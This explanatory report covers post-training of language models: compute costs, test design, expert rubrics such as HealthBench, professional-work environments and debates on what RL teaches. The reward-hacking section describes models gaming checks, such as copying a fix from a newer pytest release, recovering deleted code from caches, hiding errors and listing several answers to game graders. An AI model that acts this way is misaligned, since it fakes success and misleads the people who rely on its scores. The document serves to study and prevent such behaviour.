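A model can also become good at using one harness without becoming better at programming. To guard against this, Xiaomi trained with several simple harnesses and tested on three others, including those of OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The average score on those three rose from about 50 to 66 percent, which means much of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar harnesses.

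Large runs can fail in ways that test scores don't reveal. In one Xiaomi trial, the part of the network that assigns tokens to sub-networks drifted during training. After 20 steps, 22 percent of the sub-networks in one layer were nearly idle, up from 0.5 percent. Restoring the original assignments corrected the imbalance without changing the benchmark results, so Xiaomi did not train that part in the final run.

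### Computing before and after pretraining

Xiaomi's $2.6 million is easier to interpret next to the cost of pretraining, which has to be estimated. By the 6ND rule, pretraining MiMo-V2.6-Pro took about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives figures for a similar type of model with 37 billion active parameters, which needed 180,000 processor-hours per trillion tokens. That works out at about 1.23 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At the same speed, and at the report's price of two dollars an hour, the bill for MiMo-V2.6-Pro would be

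$$\frac{7.56 \times 10^{24}}{1.23 \times 10^{18}} \times \$2 \approx \$12.3\ \text{million}$$

Other reasonable assumptions give similar figures. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) assumes that processors reach 40 percent of their peak speed, which on NVIDIA's H100 would lower the estimated cost of pretraining to about $10.6 million. Assuming the pace of the Olmo 3 run, including its crashes, would raise it to about $14 million. Reinforcement learning would then have cost between 19 and 25 percent as much as pretraining. These estimates leave out mid-training, salaries and failed experiments, and Xiaomi may pay a different price for its processors.

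Other developers' figures vary widely. DeepSeek-V3 used 2.66 million processor-hours for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a post-training budget of more than 10 percent of the pretraining cost. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a smaller share for an open model, with about 235,000 processor-hours for pretraining and 4,000 for post-training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 17,205 hours of supervised fine-tuning for a model aimed at Indian languages and 763 for its final reinforcement learning run. These hours exclude discarded runs and tests.

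At the other extreme, Cursor reports that 85 percent of Composer 2.5's computing went into "additional training and RL". Cursor built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model for which the Chinese company Moonshot had already done the original pretraining. The 85 percent includes further pretraining, so it doesn't show how much went to reinforcement learning alone.

| Source | What it discloses | Later training compared with pretraining |
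|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | Processor-hours for both | 0.2% |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Post-training budget as a share of pretraining cost | More than 10% |
| Ettinger and colleagues | Days on the same cluster for Olmo 3 | About 19% |
| *EngGPT2* | Processor-hours for both | 1.7% |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | Cost of reinforcement learning only | 19–25%, with pretraining estimated |
| Cursor | Share of total computing, including further pretraining | Can't be separated |

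The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the Olmo 3 figure includes repeated runs to find good settings. They also depend on whether computation is measured in processor-hours or operations. EngGPT2's post-training took 1.7 percent as many processor-hours as pretraining but only about 0.7 percent as many operations. A model generates text one token at a time, and processors often wait for other machines or for a test to finish, so much of their capacity goes unused.

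Singh, citing an interview with the head of Xiaomi's MiMo team, reports a roughly equal split between pretraining and post-training. Half is a much larger share than the estimate for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, but post-training includes more than reinforcement learning, and the remark may refer to a different model. KrASIA's *Xiaomi’s Luo Fuli says Claude Fable 5 is an interim step* reports Luo's view that Anthropic's model needed a great deal of computing for reinforcement learning. She was speculating about a competitor, so her comment isn't evidence of how much Anthropic used.

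### Choosing problems and writing checks

Xiaomi's programming tasks draw heavily on earlier human work. Many start from bug reports and fixes that programmers had published on GitHub. Xiaomi's employees contributed requests from their daily work, and the company licensed other tasks from data vendors. Models then wrote many of the task descriptions and tests. For cybersecurity, Xiaomi used a public collection of tens of thousands of bugs that people had confirmed by hand.

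A check can pass bad solutions if it is too loose, or fail good ones if it is too strict. A program that accepts only "11.25 ml" would fail a model that sensibly rounded the paracetamol dose. A pharmacist knows how precisely an oral syringe can measure, and so which rounded answers the program should accept. The program also can't detect faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number, so the pharmacist might vary the child's weight and the strength of the medicine to make lucky answers less likely.

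The cybersecurity tasks needed similar care because the model has to build an input that triggers a particular bug, and a large program may crash for dozens of other reasons. Another test of this skill accepts an input if it crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. This can give the wrong result if the repair was incomplete or something else changed between versions. Xiaomi instead compares the type and location of the crash with the original bug report.

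Before using a coding task, Xiaomi checks its tests. The tests written for the bug must fail on the faulty code and pass once the known fix is in place, and the results must stay the same over eight reruns. A model then tries the task four times, and another model compares each attempt with the task description. The tests may be too strict if a solution that looks correct fails them, or may be missing something if one that looks wrong passes.

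### Reward hacking

A model can also earn a high score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. This is called reward hacking, and training reinforces it like any other high-scoring behaviour.

Xiaomi documented a clear example in which a model was given an old copy of pytest, a widely used program for testing Python code, and a description of a bug to fix. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned looking for a more recent fix. It then installed a newer release of pytest, in which the developers had already fixed the bug, and read the fix in the source code. A model that copies a patch this way can pass every test and earn full marks, but it has practised finding answers rather than fixing bugs.

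The clearest signs were in the record of the attempt, where the model wrote out its plan in its reasoning and ran commands to install the same program it was supposed to repair. Reviewers can also look for downloads from the project's website, or for a patch that closely matches the published one. Across a whole run, warning signs include a training score that rises while results on private tests stay flat, and a sudden jump to near-perfect scores. Karpathy described a run in which a model judge began giving full marks to mathematics answers that turned out to trail off into "dhdhdhdh".

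To prevent such shortcuts, Xiaomi cut off network access, removed later versions from the project's history and deleted leftover files that might contain the solution. It then had a "hack agent", a model assigned to cheat, search the environments for remaining leaks. The agent found many that the engineers had missed, and they repeated the process until it found no more. During training, any attempt that a grader confirmed as cheating scored zero.

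Confirmed cheating stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout the final run, but 2 percent of a step would be about 500 attempts, and the figure doesn't include any cheating the grader missed. Better models also find less obvious leaks. In Cursor's feature-deletion tasks, the model once recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found these cases with automated monitoring.

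Some shortcuts pass the tests without cheating but can make the code harder to maintain. When Xiaomi trained the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash on coding tasks using only test results, the model increasingly wrote code that hid errors, relaxed safety checks or added special cases in case a test needed them. To fix this, Xiaomi had a grader compare the solutions that passed and give more credit to the better ones, which led to smaller and more precise code changes.

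## Rubrics and practice tasks written by domain experts

Xiaomi's extra grader compared programs that had already passed their tests, but a legal memo or a clinical answer has no such tests. Two good lawyers may organise the same memo differently, and a program that searched for a particular sentence would fail one of their memos. Checking only the conclusion isn't enough either, because a model can reach the right legal conclusion while omitting a decisive fact or citing the wrong statute, as Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *LexReward*.

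Developers therefore pay domain experts to write down what good work consists of, usually as a rubric whose criteria can add or subtract points. A grader model then checks which criteria each answer meets.

### Writing a rubric for the warfarin question

Suppose the pharmacist now writes a rubric for the question about ibuprofen and warfarin. She starts with a question that a patient sent to her clinic and removes anything that could identify him. She then has a current model answer it several times to check that the task isn't too easy. In this invented example, most answers leave out the warning signs of a bleed, and one includes advice to stop taking warfarin while using ibuprofen. Stopping warfarin could lead to a clot or a stroke.

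Experts commonly start by looking for where models fail. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) describe how lawyers, bankers and consultants wrote test tasks while checking how leading models handled them, and revised the tasks to expose weaknesses. In work by Cai and colleagues, legal experts listed what a good answer needs, then compared models' answers with reference answers to find errors that the list had missed.

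The pharmacist settles on four criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | +5 |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist about alternatives | +3 |
| Lists warning signs of bleeding | +2 |
| Tells the patient to stop warfarin without supervision | −4 |

An answer that meets the first, second and last criteria scores 5 + 3 − 4, or 4 points out of a possible 10. For training, software usually converts the points to a number between 0 and 1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula as

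$$r(x,y) = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

where w is a criterion's points and s is 1 if the grader finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not. The clip turns negative totals into 0. This answer gets 0.4.

Experts need to choose the weights as carefully as the criteria. A reply that says only "ask your pharmacist about alternatives" scores 3, while the answer that tells the patient to stop his warfarin scores 4. Reinforcement learning would therefore favour the dangerous answer. The pharmacist who wrote the rubric could fix this case by raising the penalty for that advice to 10 points.

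She also has to word each criterion so that a grader can apply it without knowing pharmacology. "Gives suitable safety advice" would leave the grader to decide what is suitable. "Lists warning signs" is better, but a grader might accept "watch for side effects", so she changes it to "names at least two signs of bleeding, such as black stools or unusual bruising".

Next, she marks a few dozen answers herself and compares her marks with the grader's. Where they differ, she checks whether the grader misread the answer or the criterion was unclear. The APEX-Agents team compared its grader's marks with 747 judgements by experts who couldn't see those marks, and the grader matched 98.5 percent of the judgements. The team also had other experts complete 96 of the tasks from scratch. This revealed minor problems in about one task in ten, and the team then corrected similar problems across the rest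 of the set.

Expert criteria aren't always the best way to choose among answers. Cai and colleagues used several scoring methods to choose among five models' answers to questions about Chinese law. On a set of tests about legal content, the models averaged 49.6 percent. Choosing answers with the rubric raised this to 60.3 percent, but choosing them with Skywork, a general-purpose reward model, raised it to 68.0 percent. Rubrics often give answers of different quality the same score. When the team trained its own reward model on pairs that the rubric had ranked, the result rose to 66.3 percent.

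### HealthBench

HealthBench is a medical test for language models that OpenAI released in 2025 after working with 262 physicians. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 5,000 clinical conversations with about 48,000 clinician-written criteria. Each conversation has its own rubric, with positive and negative points. A separate set of consensus criteria covers broader requirements, such as stating an emergency referral clearly.

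A model grades the answers. To see how much the rubrics help, Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 of the prompts and, for each, paired an answer that practitioners had approved with a deliberately altered version. They counted how often different graders scored the approved answer higher. Every grader did better with a rubric than without one, and the smallest model improved the most.

Recent models are usually scored on HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 tasks in which a clinician asks the model for help with patient care, documentation or research. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model 63.4 percent, compared with 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 52.1 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI ran these tests itself and adjusted the scores for length, because long answers tend to score higher. The *APEX Benchmarks* leaderboards from Mercor, which recruits experts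 for AI work, give GPT-6 Astra a similar 64.5 percent, so even the best models miss more than a third of the available points.

### Using rubrics for training

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used rubrics as the reward in reinforcement learning. They collected about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 scientific ones. Few of these came with rubrics, so OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics, guided by reference answers. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

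One task asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly can do harm. An automatic check could test for 150, but the rubric also gives credit for using the formula, showing the calculation and explaining why the doctor should give less.

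The team trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 attempts at each prompt. In one version, the grader judged each criterion separately and software added up the points. In another, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. The second version did better overall. It scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench and 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, than a model trained on marks from a grader with no rubric. These gains are relative, so a 31 percent gain would raise a score of 20 to about 26.

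The quality of a model-written rubric depends on the question and reference answer the model is given. One science question is about how "immulcifiers" (apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. Its one-sentence reference answer says only that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, so o3-mini had to invent most of the seven criteria. It kept the garbled word and offered four points for explaining it, a mistake a chemist would probably have noticed.

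### One judgement, many attempts

The pharmacist's written answer didn't show that she had decided against recommending food with ibuprofen. In a rubric, she can subtract points from any answer that says food makes the combination safe, however the answer is worded.

This is the main economic advantage of a rubric over a demonstration. Suppose a developer orders 10,000 tasks, and each takes an expert three hours at $100 an hour. The bill is $3 million. If the experts write demonstrations, the developer gets 10,000 answers to imitate. If they write rubrics, and training draws each task four times with 16 attempts each time, the rubrics score

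$$10{,}000 \times 4 \times 16 = 640{,}000\ \text{attempts}$$

That comes to about $4.69 of expert time per attempt, not far above the roughly $3.50 Xiaomi spent on computing. Marking every attempt by hand, at ten minutes each, would take another 107,000 hours and cost $10.7 million, and training would have to wait for the marks at every step. A rubric can be applied as soon as the model finishes an attempt, and the developer can reuse it on the next model. Any mistakes in the rubric are reused too, so one badly worded criterion can distort the marks for every attempt at a task.

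Gunjal and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, grader gives a mark without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, grader compares with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
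| Reinforcement learning with model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

The test favours the last two methods because it scores answers with the same kind of criteria as the training. Good demonstrations can also produce better results than this table shows. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, supervised fine-tuning on a published set of answers gave a 4-billion-parameter model a HealthBench score of 35.1, compared with 31.9 for reinforcement learning with summed criteria. But the fine-tuned models did worse outside health. Fine-tuning lowered an 8-billion-parameter version's score on GPQA-Diamond by 12 points, while rubric training raised it by nearly seven.

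### Environments that imitate professional work

Many professional tasks involve more than answering a question. A junior lawyer might have to find the current draft of a contract, read the client's emails and send back a marked-up copy. To train or test a model on such work, developers need an environment with the files, the software, a request for a finished piece of work and a way to score the result.

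The APEX-Agents team built 33 of these, which it calls worlds. Teams of professionals took on roles such as partner, analyst and client and spent five to ten days on a project. In one world, consultants planned a wellness company's international expansion by sending emails, doing research and producing spreadsheets and slides. The worlds contain an average of 166 files each. Experts then wrote tasks that a model could complete only by using those files and nine applications, including mail, chat and spreadsheets.

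In one short task, the model has to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio using the share price from a valuation spreadsheet and the earnings per share from a particular set of accounts. The answer is a single number, but getting it right depends on choosing the correct files.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test, covers a wider range of work, from nursing to film editing. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs. Each task included a request, a finished example and usually some reference files, and at least three people reviewed it. For the main results, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with the human version without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

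| | HealthBench | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Replies in a conversation about health | Produces a document, spreadsheet or other file | Works through project files, then usually sends a message |
| Tasks | 5,000 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Experts | 262 physicians | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | 256 professionals with 12.9 years' experience on average |
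| Time a professional would need | Not stated | 7 hours on average | 1.8 hours on average |
| Scoring | A model applies weighted criteria | Experts compare the result with human work | A model applies criteria, and the answer must meet all of them |

GDPval also trained a model to make the comparisons. Its choices matched those of human experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. Agreement was much higher in APEX-Agents, probably because its grader has a narrower task. Checking whether a message contains the right ratio is easier than deciding which of two reports a manager would prefer.

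Requiring an answer to meet every criterion makes sense for a test, since a memo with one serious error isn't finished, but it is less useful for training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the best model in the first APEX-Agents results, completed 36.7 percent of the tasks at least once in eight runs and 13.4 percent every time, so about 23 percent of the tasks produced both successes and failures. If GRPO used pass-or-fail scores and groups of eight attempts, the model would learn nothing from the other 77 percent. Vidgen and colleagues suggest training on the share of criteria met, which would give partial credit.

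GDPval and APEX-Agents are tests, and scores on both have risen quickly. In the first GDPval results, experts judged Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the human version in 47.6 percent of comparisons. The best model later reached roughly 74 percent in the same kind of comparison. On APEX-Agents, part of the rise came from clearer tasks. Gemini 3 Flash led in January 2026 with 24.0 percent on a single run, and Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* reports 43.5 percent for Claude Opus 5. After the test was revised in September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.6 percent, and Mercor's leaderboard now shows Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2 percent.

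Testing and training overlap. HealthBench began as a test, but researchers now train on some of its conversations and hold back the rest. Mercor, which runs tests, also advertises more than 50,000 expert-written tasks for training. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra had "targeted training for professional environments" but doesn't say who made the tasks.

Training of this kind doesn't guarantee better results on every version of a test. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares models independently, found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an adapted version of GDPval. On the usual Elo scale, that means Astra would win about 44 percent of direct comparisons with Sol. Astra also took fewer steps per task, 24 compared with 45.

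Mercor's results may be another reason for caution. In Mercor's run, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.3 percent on the public GDPval tasks, a figure that isn't comparable with the win rates from OpenAI's experts. It scored 75.8 percent on an extended version with new tasks from Mercor's experts. The new tasks may be harder, or models may have trained on material similar to the public tasks.

### Several answers at once

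In July 2026, Mercor noticed that models were raising their APEX-Agents scores by giving several answers to questions with only one correct answer. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call this "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. The criteria checked whether the correct answer was present, so a model could get full credit for listing three possible valuations if one was right, even though a banker who sent a client three valuations and no recommendation would not have done the job.

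The tasks were partly to blame, because giving both results is reasonable if the files don't say whether to use a mean or a median. Mercor's experts therefore audited the tasks three times, kept 80 in each of the three professions, and added the missing information to emails and other files. Mercor also told models not to give multiple answers and introduced a grader that awards no points for them.

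Some older models scored more than 20 percentage points lower with the new grader than with an ordinary one, but most of the newest models' scores did not fall. The new grader also rejected 8.0 percent of correct answers, up from 5.3 percent. Mercor considered this acceptable because the grader caught far more scattergunning and was more accurate than the average of three human graders.

### Credit for missing content

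Graders can also give points for something the answer doesn't contain. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to attend check-ups after a heart procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

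To find out how often this happens, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion. Another model deleted everything that met the criterion and left the general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0 percent of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8 percent. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with these graders, the reward went up while scores from a panel of three stronger models went down.

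Awarding points for a single criterion by mistake can reverse the effect of training on an answer. Suppose four answers to the warfarin question receive 8, 7, 7 and 5 points. The mean is 6.75, so the first answer has an advantage of +1.25 before any division by the standard deviation. If 3 of its points were for advice about alternatives that it never gave, its true score is 5, the mean is 6, and its advantage should have been −1. Training would then make the answer more likely when it should make it less likely.

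Fan and Yoon's fix has the grader give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports that content. Only the lowest score counts. A small model also tries to answer factual questions from the trained model's reply alone, which is hard if the reply contains only general remarks. Between stages of training, the software rewrites vague criteria and gives more weight to criteria the trained model keeps failing. During training on HealthBench, it revised 45 percent of the criteria at least once.

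A 4-billion-parameter model scored 8.8 percent on the accuracy part of HealthBench's hardest questions before training, 10.6 percent after ordinary GRPO and 13.0 percent with the full repair. Removing only the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points. The gains look promising, but each result comes from a single training run. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 13.3 percent without the repair, so the choice of training algorithm may matter just as much.

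### Higher scores and worse answers

A rubric can reward the wrong behaviour even when the grader applies every criterion correctly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes this to adding up the points, because a model that misses the most important decision can make up the lost points with easier material that nobody asked for.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage, which was the ordinary HealthBench score, and its appropriateness, which was the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria. They had kept the consensus criteria out of training. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 percent, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 percent. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters. It failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long reply.

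Models rather than clinicians scored both measures. But two graders that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained model's. One did so in about 66 percent of comparisons and the other in about 94 percent.

The incentive was visible before training began. The team edited answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Mentioning an extra medical item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the score by only 0.9 points, about the same change as a harmless paraphrase produced. An answer that dropped the key advice but mentioned one more item could therefore score well above the original.

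The proposed repair, called ProRubric, puts related criteria into groups and gives points only when an answer meets everything in a group. For the warfarin rubric, one group could require the answer to state the bleeding risk and not tell the patient to stop warfarin. It would be worth 9 points, because ProRubric adds up the size of the weights and ignores their signs. A second group, worth 5 points, could require both the advice about alternatives and the warning signs. The scores would change as follows:

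| Answer | Summed criteria | Grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|
| States the bleeding risk and nothing else | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Gives the advice about alternatives and the warning signs, but never says that ibuprofen adds to the risk | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| States the risk and advises asking about alternatives, but tells the patient to stop warfarin | 0.40 | 0 |
| Does everything right | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ProRubric also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that cancels its points, such as advice that would delay urgent care. The researchers compared this with simpler changes:

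| Training of Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Summed criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Summed criteria, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the problem. Giving one overall mark, the method that did best for Gunjal and colleagues, is simpler than ProRubric and worked about as well in medicine. It helped much less than ProRubric in science, where the criteria required derivations. In a separate comparison with summed criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing.

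ProRubric recovered less than two-fifths of the lost appropriateness in the 4-billion-parameter model. The reward still adds up points across groups, so adding material raises the score, and the trained model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The untrained model's answers were still the most appropriate in the table, partly because they were cautious and left out much of what the rubrics required.

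## What each stage can teach, and where to put expert data

Rubric training raised the coverage scores of small medical models, but the scores don't show whether the models learned new medicine or only began to include more of their existing knowledge in their answers. Many researchers believe that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that the later stages only train it to use that knowledge. If so, a developer who pays pharmacists to write drug facts into fine-tuning data is probably wasting money, and should instead pay them to show the model which facts a patient needs.

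### A thousand examples

The usual source for this belief is LIMA, a 2023 experiment by Zhou and colleagues. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning, and got a capable general assistant. A thousand answers can't contain much medicine, history or programming, so the model must already have had that knowledge. Zhou and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model which style and format to use with people.

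LIMA showed how little fine-tuning data a general assistant needs, but it couldn't show how much a far larger set might teach. Researchers have since tested its claim that models learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining by changing one stage at a time. Some of the results support the claim. For example, when Rathi and Radford filtered medical content out of the pretraining data, chat training didn't supply the missing knowledge.

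*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) also offers some theoretical support. It mathematically analyses a simple task in which the model sees a few inputs and outputs and has to work out the hidden weights that connect them. Fine-tuning worked best with a small set of examples that were hard for the pretrained model. Larger sets could make the model worse, because examples outside the gap in its knowledge interfered with what it had learned in pretraining. Reinforcement learning needed many more examples, and they couldn't be too hard. However, the analysis leaves out a lot of real reinforcement learning. The model makes no random attempts, and training simply penalises errors in its final answer.

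### One attempt or a hundred

Researchers disagree most about reinforcement learning. A model that scores higher afterwards may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. To tell these apart, researchers let the model try each problem many times and measure pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts.

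If every attempt at a problem has the same chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that has a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. An ordinary test allows only one attempt, so the model would usually appear unable to solve the problem. If training raised the chance per attempt to 60 percent, the test score would jump, even though the model could already solve the problem occasionally before that training.

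Training can even reduce the number of problems a model can solve while its test score rises. In this invented example, a test has only two problems:

| | Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | Average score, one attempt | Average score, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% | 2% | 87% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

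Most users would still prefer the trained model. A patient who asks about ibuprofen gets one answer, and a hundred answers would help only if someone could pick out the correct one.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which they compared before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percent ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run, the score for one attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts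 (pass@256) fell.

Lucky guesses could explain some of this. If a guess has a 1 percent chance of being right, 100 guesses will include a correct one 63 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a test of school mathematics, the base model and the trained model each solved 25 such problems. The base model used sound reasoning at least once on 24 of them, and the trained model did so on 23. In programming, where guessing almost never passes a full set of tests, the curves crossed in the same way.

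The researchers also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. These were among the solutions it was already likely to write, although this check covered only two problems. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning outperformed its base model however many attempts each was given. Answers from a stronger source can apparently teach methods that a model wouldn't find by itself, which is a reason to pay experts for demonstrations on problems the model never solves.

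Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning. The best-known example is ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, which brought large improvements on artificial reasoning tasks that base models handled badly. Also in 2025, Yuan and colleagues trained models to combine functions, and the models then solved combinations that the base model couldn't. Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training, or tasks in which a model acts over many steps, would change their result. Single-attempt scores can't show whether reinforcement learning added new abilities, because a rise like the one in MiMo-V2.6-Pro's software score during reinforcement learning could reflect new abilities, better reliability or both.

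### A controlled test of both views

This dispute is hard to settle with ordinary models because nobody knows exactly what was in their pretraining data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all of that data by training models with 100 million parameters from scratch on software-generated word problems, such as working out how many animals live in several zoos. The software could set the number of arithmetic operations each problem required. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

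Zhang and colleagues pretrained the models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied GRPO with 200,000 problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score but never pass@128, whichever range they used. This matches what Yue and colleagues found.

But when reinforcement learning used harder problems, with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, pass@128 rose by as much as 42 percent. It rose even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved and which weren't in that training run. The models had learned the individual operations in pretraining, and reinforcement learning taught them to carry out longer chains. The gains faded when the model had already mastered the training problems or when they were far too hard for it.

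Another experiment tested whether a skill would carry over to a different setting, such as from problems about zoos to problems about schools. During pretraining, the models saw problems of every length in the first setting but only two-step problems in the second. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0.1 percent or less of pretraining, the models didn't learn to solve its longer problems. At 1 percent they did, and they improved even on problems that took 20 operations.

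The two groups had therefore tested models on different kinds of tasks. Yue and colleagues used mathematics and programming tests. Pretraining covers these subjects heavily, so the base models could already solve most of the problems they would ever solve. The experiments with artificial tasks left much more room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities if pretraining has taught the component skills and the tasks are at the edge of what the model can do. They recommend tasks that the model fails in a single attempt but solves at least once in many attempts.

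It is unclear how far this applies to medicine. Every problem in the experiment needs only a few arithmetic operations, but a clinical answer may depend on hundreds of separate facts. A model that has learned how warfarin and ibuprofen each affect bleeding could perhaps be trained to combine those facts in a new case. A model whose training data never mentioned an obscure interaction would have nothing to combine, and all 16 of its attempts might fail.

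### When fine-tuning is large enough to teach

Fine-tuning can use far more data now than it did in LIMA. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, point out that post-training can now use hundreds of billions of tokens, as many as GPT-3 used in pretraining. They argue that developers no longer use it just to bring out what a model already knows. When a difficult new benchmark appears, developers make large amounts of similar training data, and models master the benchmark within about a year.

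To test this, they skipped pretraining altogether. A model with random parameters has no knowledge to bring out, so if that were all fine-tuning did, it should learn almost nothing. They fine-tuned models of four sizes on about 100 billion tokens of worked solutions, either in mathematics or in programming. Some models started from random parameters, some from a brief pretraining on 10 billion tokens of general text, and some from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, which had trained on 18 trillion. The table gives the scores for a single attempt at the largest size, 14 billion parameters:

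| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | Competitive programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 trillion tokens | None | 56.5% | 4.3% | 8.8% |
| None | About 100 billion tokens | 79.2% | 29.0% | 51.0% |
| 10 billion tokens | About 100 billion tokens | 88.0% | 42.2% | 53.9% |
| 18 trillion tokens | About 100 billion tokens | 92.5% | 44.8% | 60.3% |

The models that skipped pretraining did far better than LIMA's conclusion would suggest. Even the brief pretraining closed much of the remaining gap for most model sizes. Its general text wasn't chosen to cover mathematics or programming, so Hassid and colleagues suspect that the pretraining helped mainly by teaching basic language and giving fine-tuning a better starting point.

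But 100 billion tokens is as much as Olmo 3 used in mid-training, so these models had a small pretraining on a single subject. Fine-tuning answers at this scale also tend to come from other models that were pretrained. Without pretraining, models trained on mathematics did poorly at programming, and vice versa. Fully pretrained models fine-tuned on one of these subjects also did poorly at the other.

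Hassid and colleagues acknowledge that mathematics and programming suit this approach because they need relatively little knowledge of the world. Their experiment therefore doesn't conflict with the medical filtering experiment, since a model can learn a procedure from enough worked solutions but still needs to train on a wide range of text to learn a large number of facts. Hassid and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, which they say requires pretraining so that some attempts succeed.

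The amount of data also affects the cost of having experts write it. The mathematics set had about 3.2 million questions and answers. If pharmacists earning $100 an hour spent half an hour on each, a medical set of that size would cost $160 million, and one the size of LIMA's would cost $50,000.

### Mid-training, and moving data earlier

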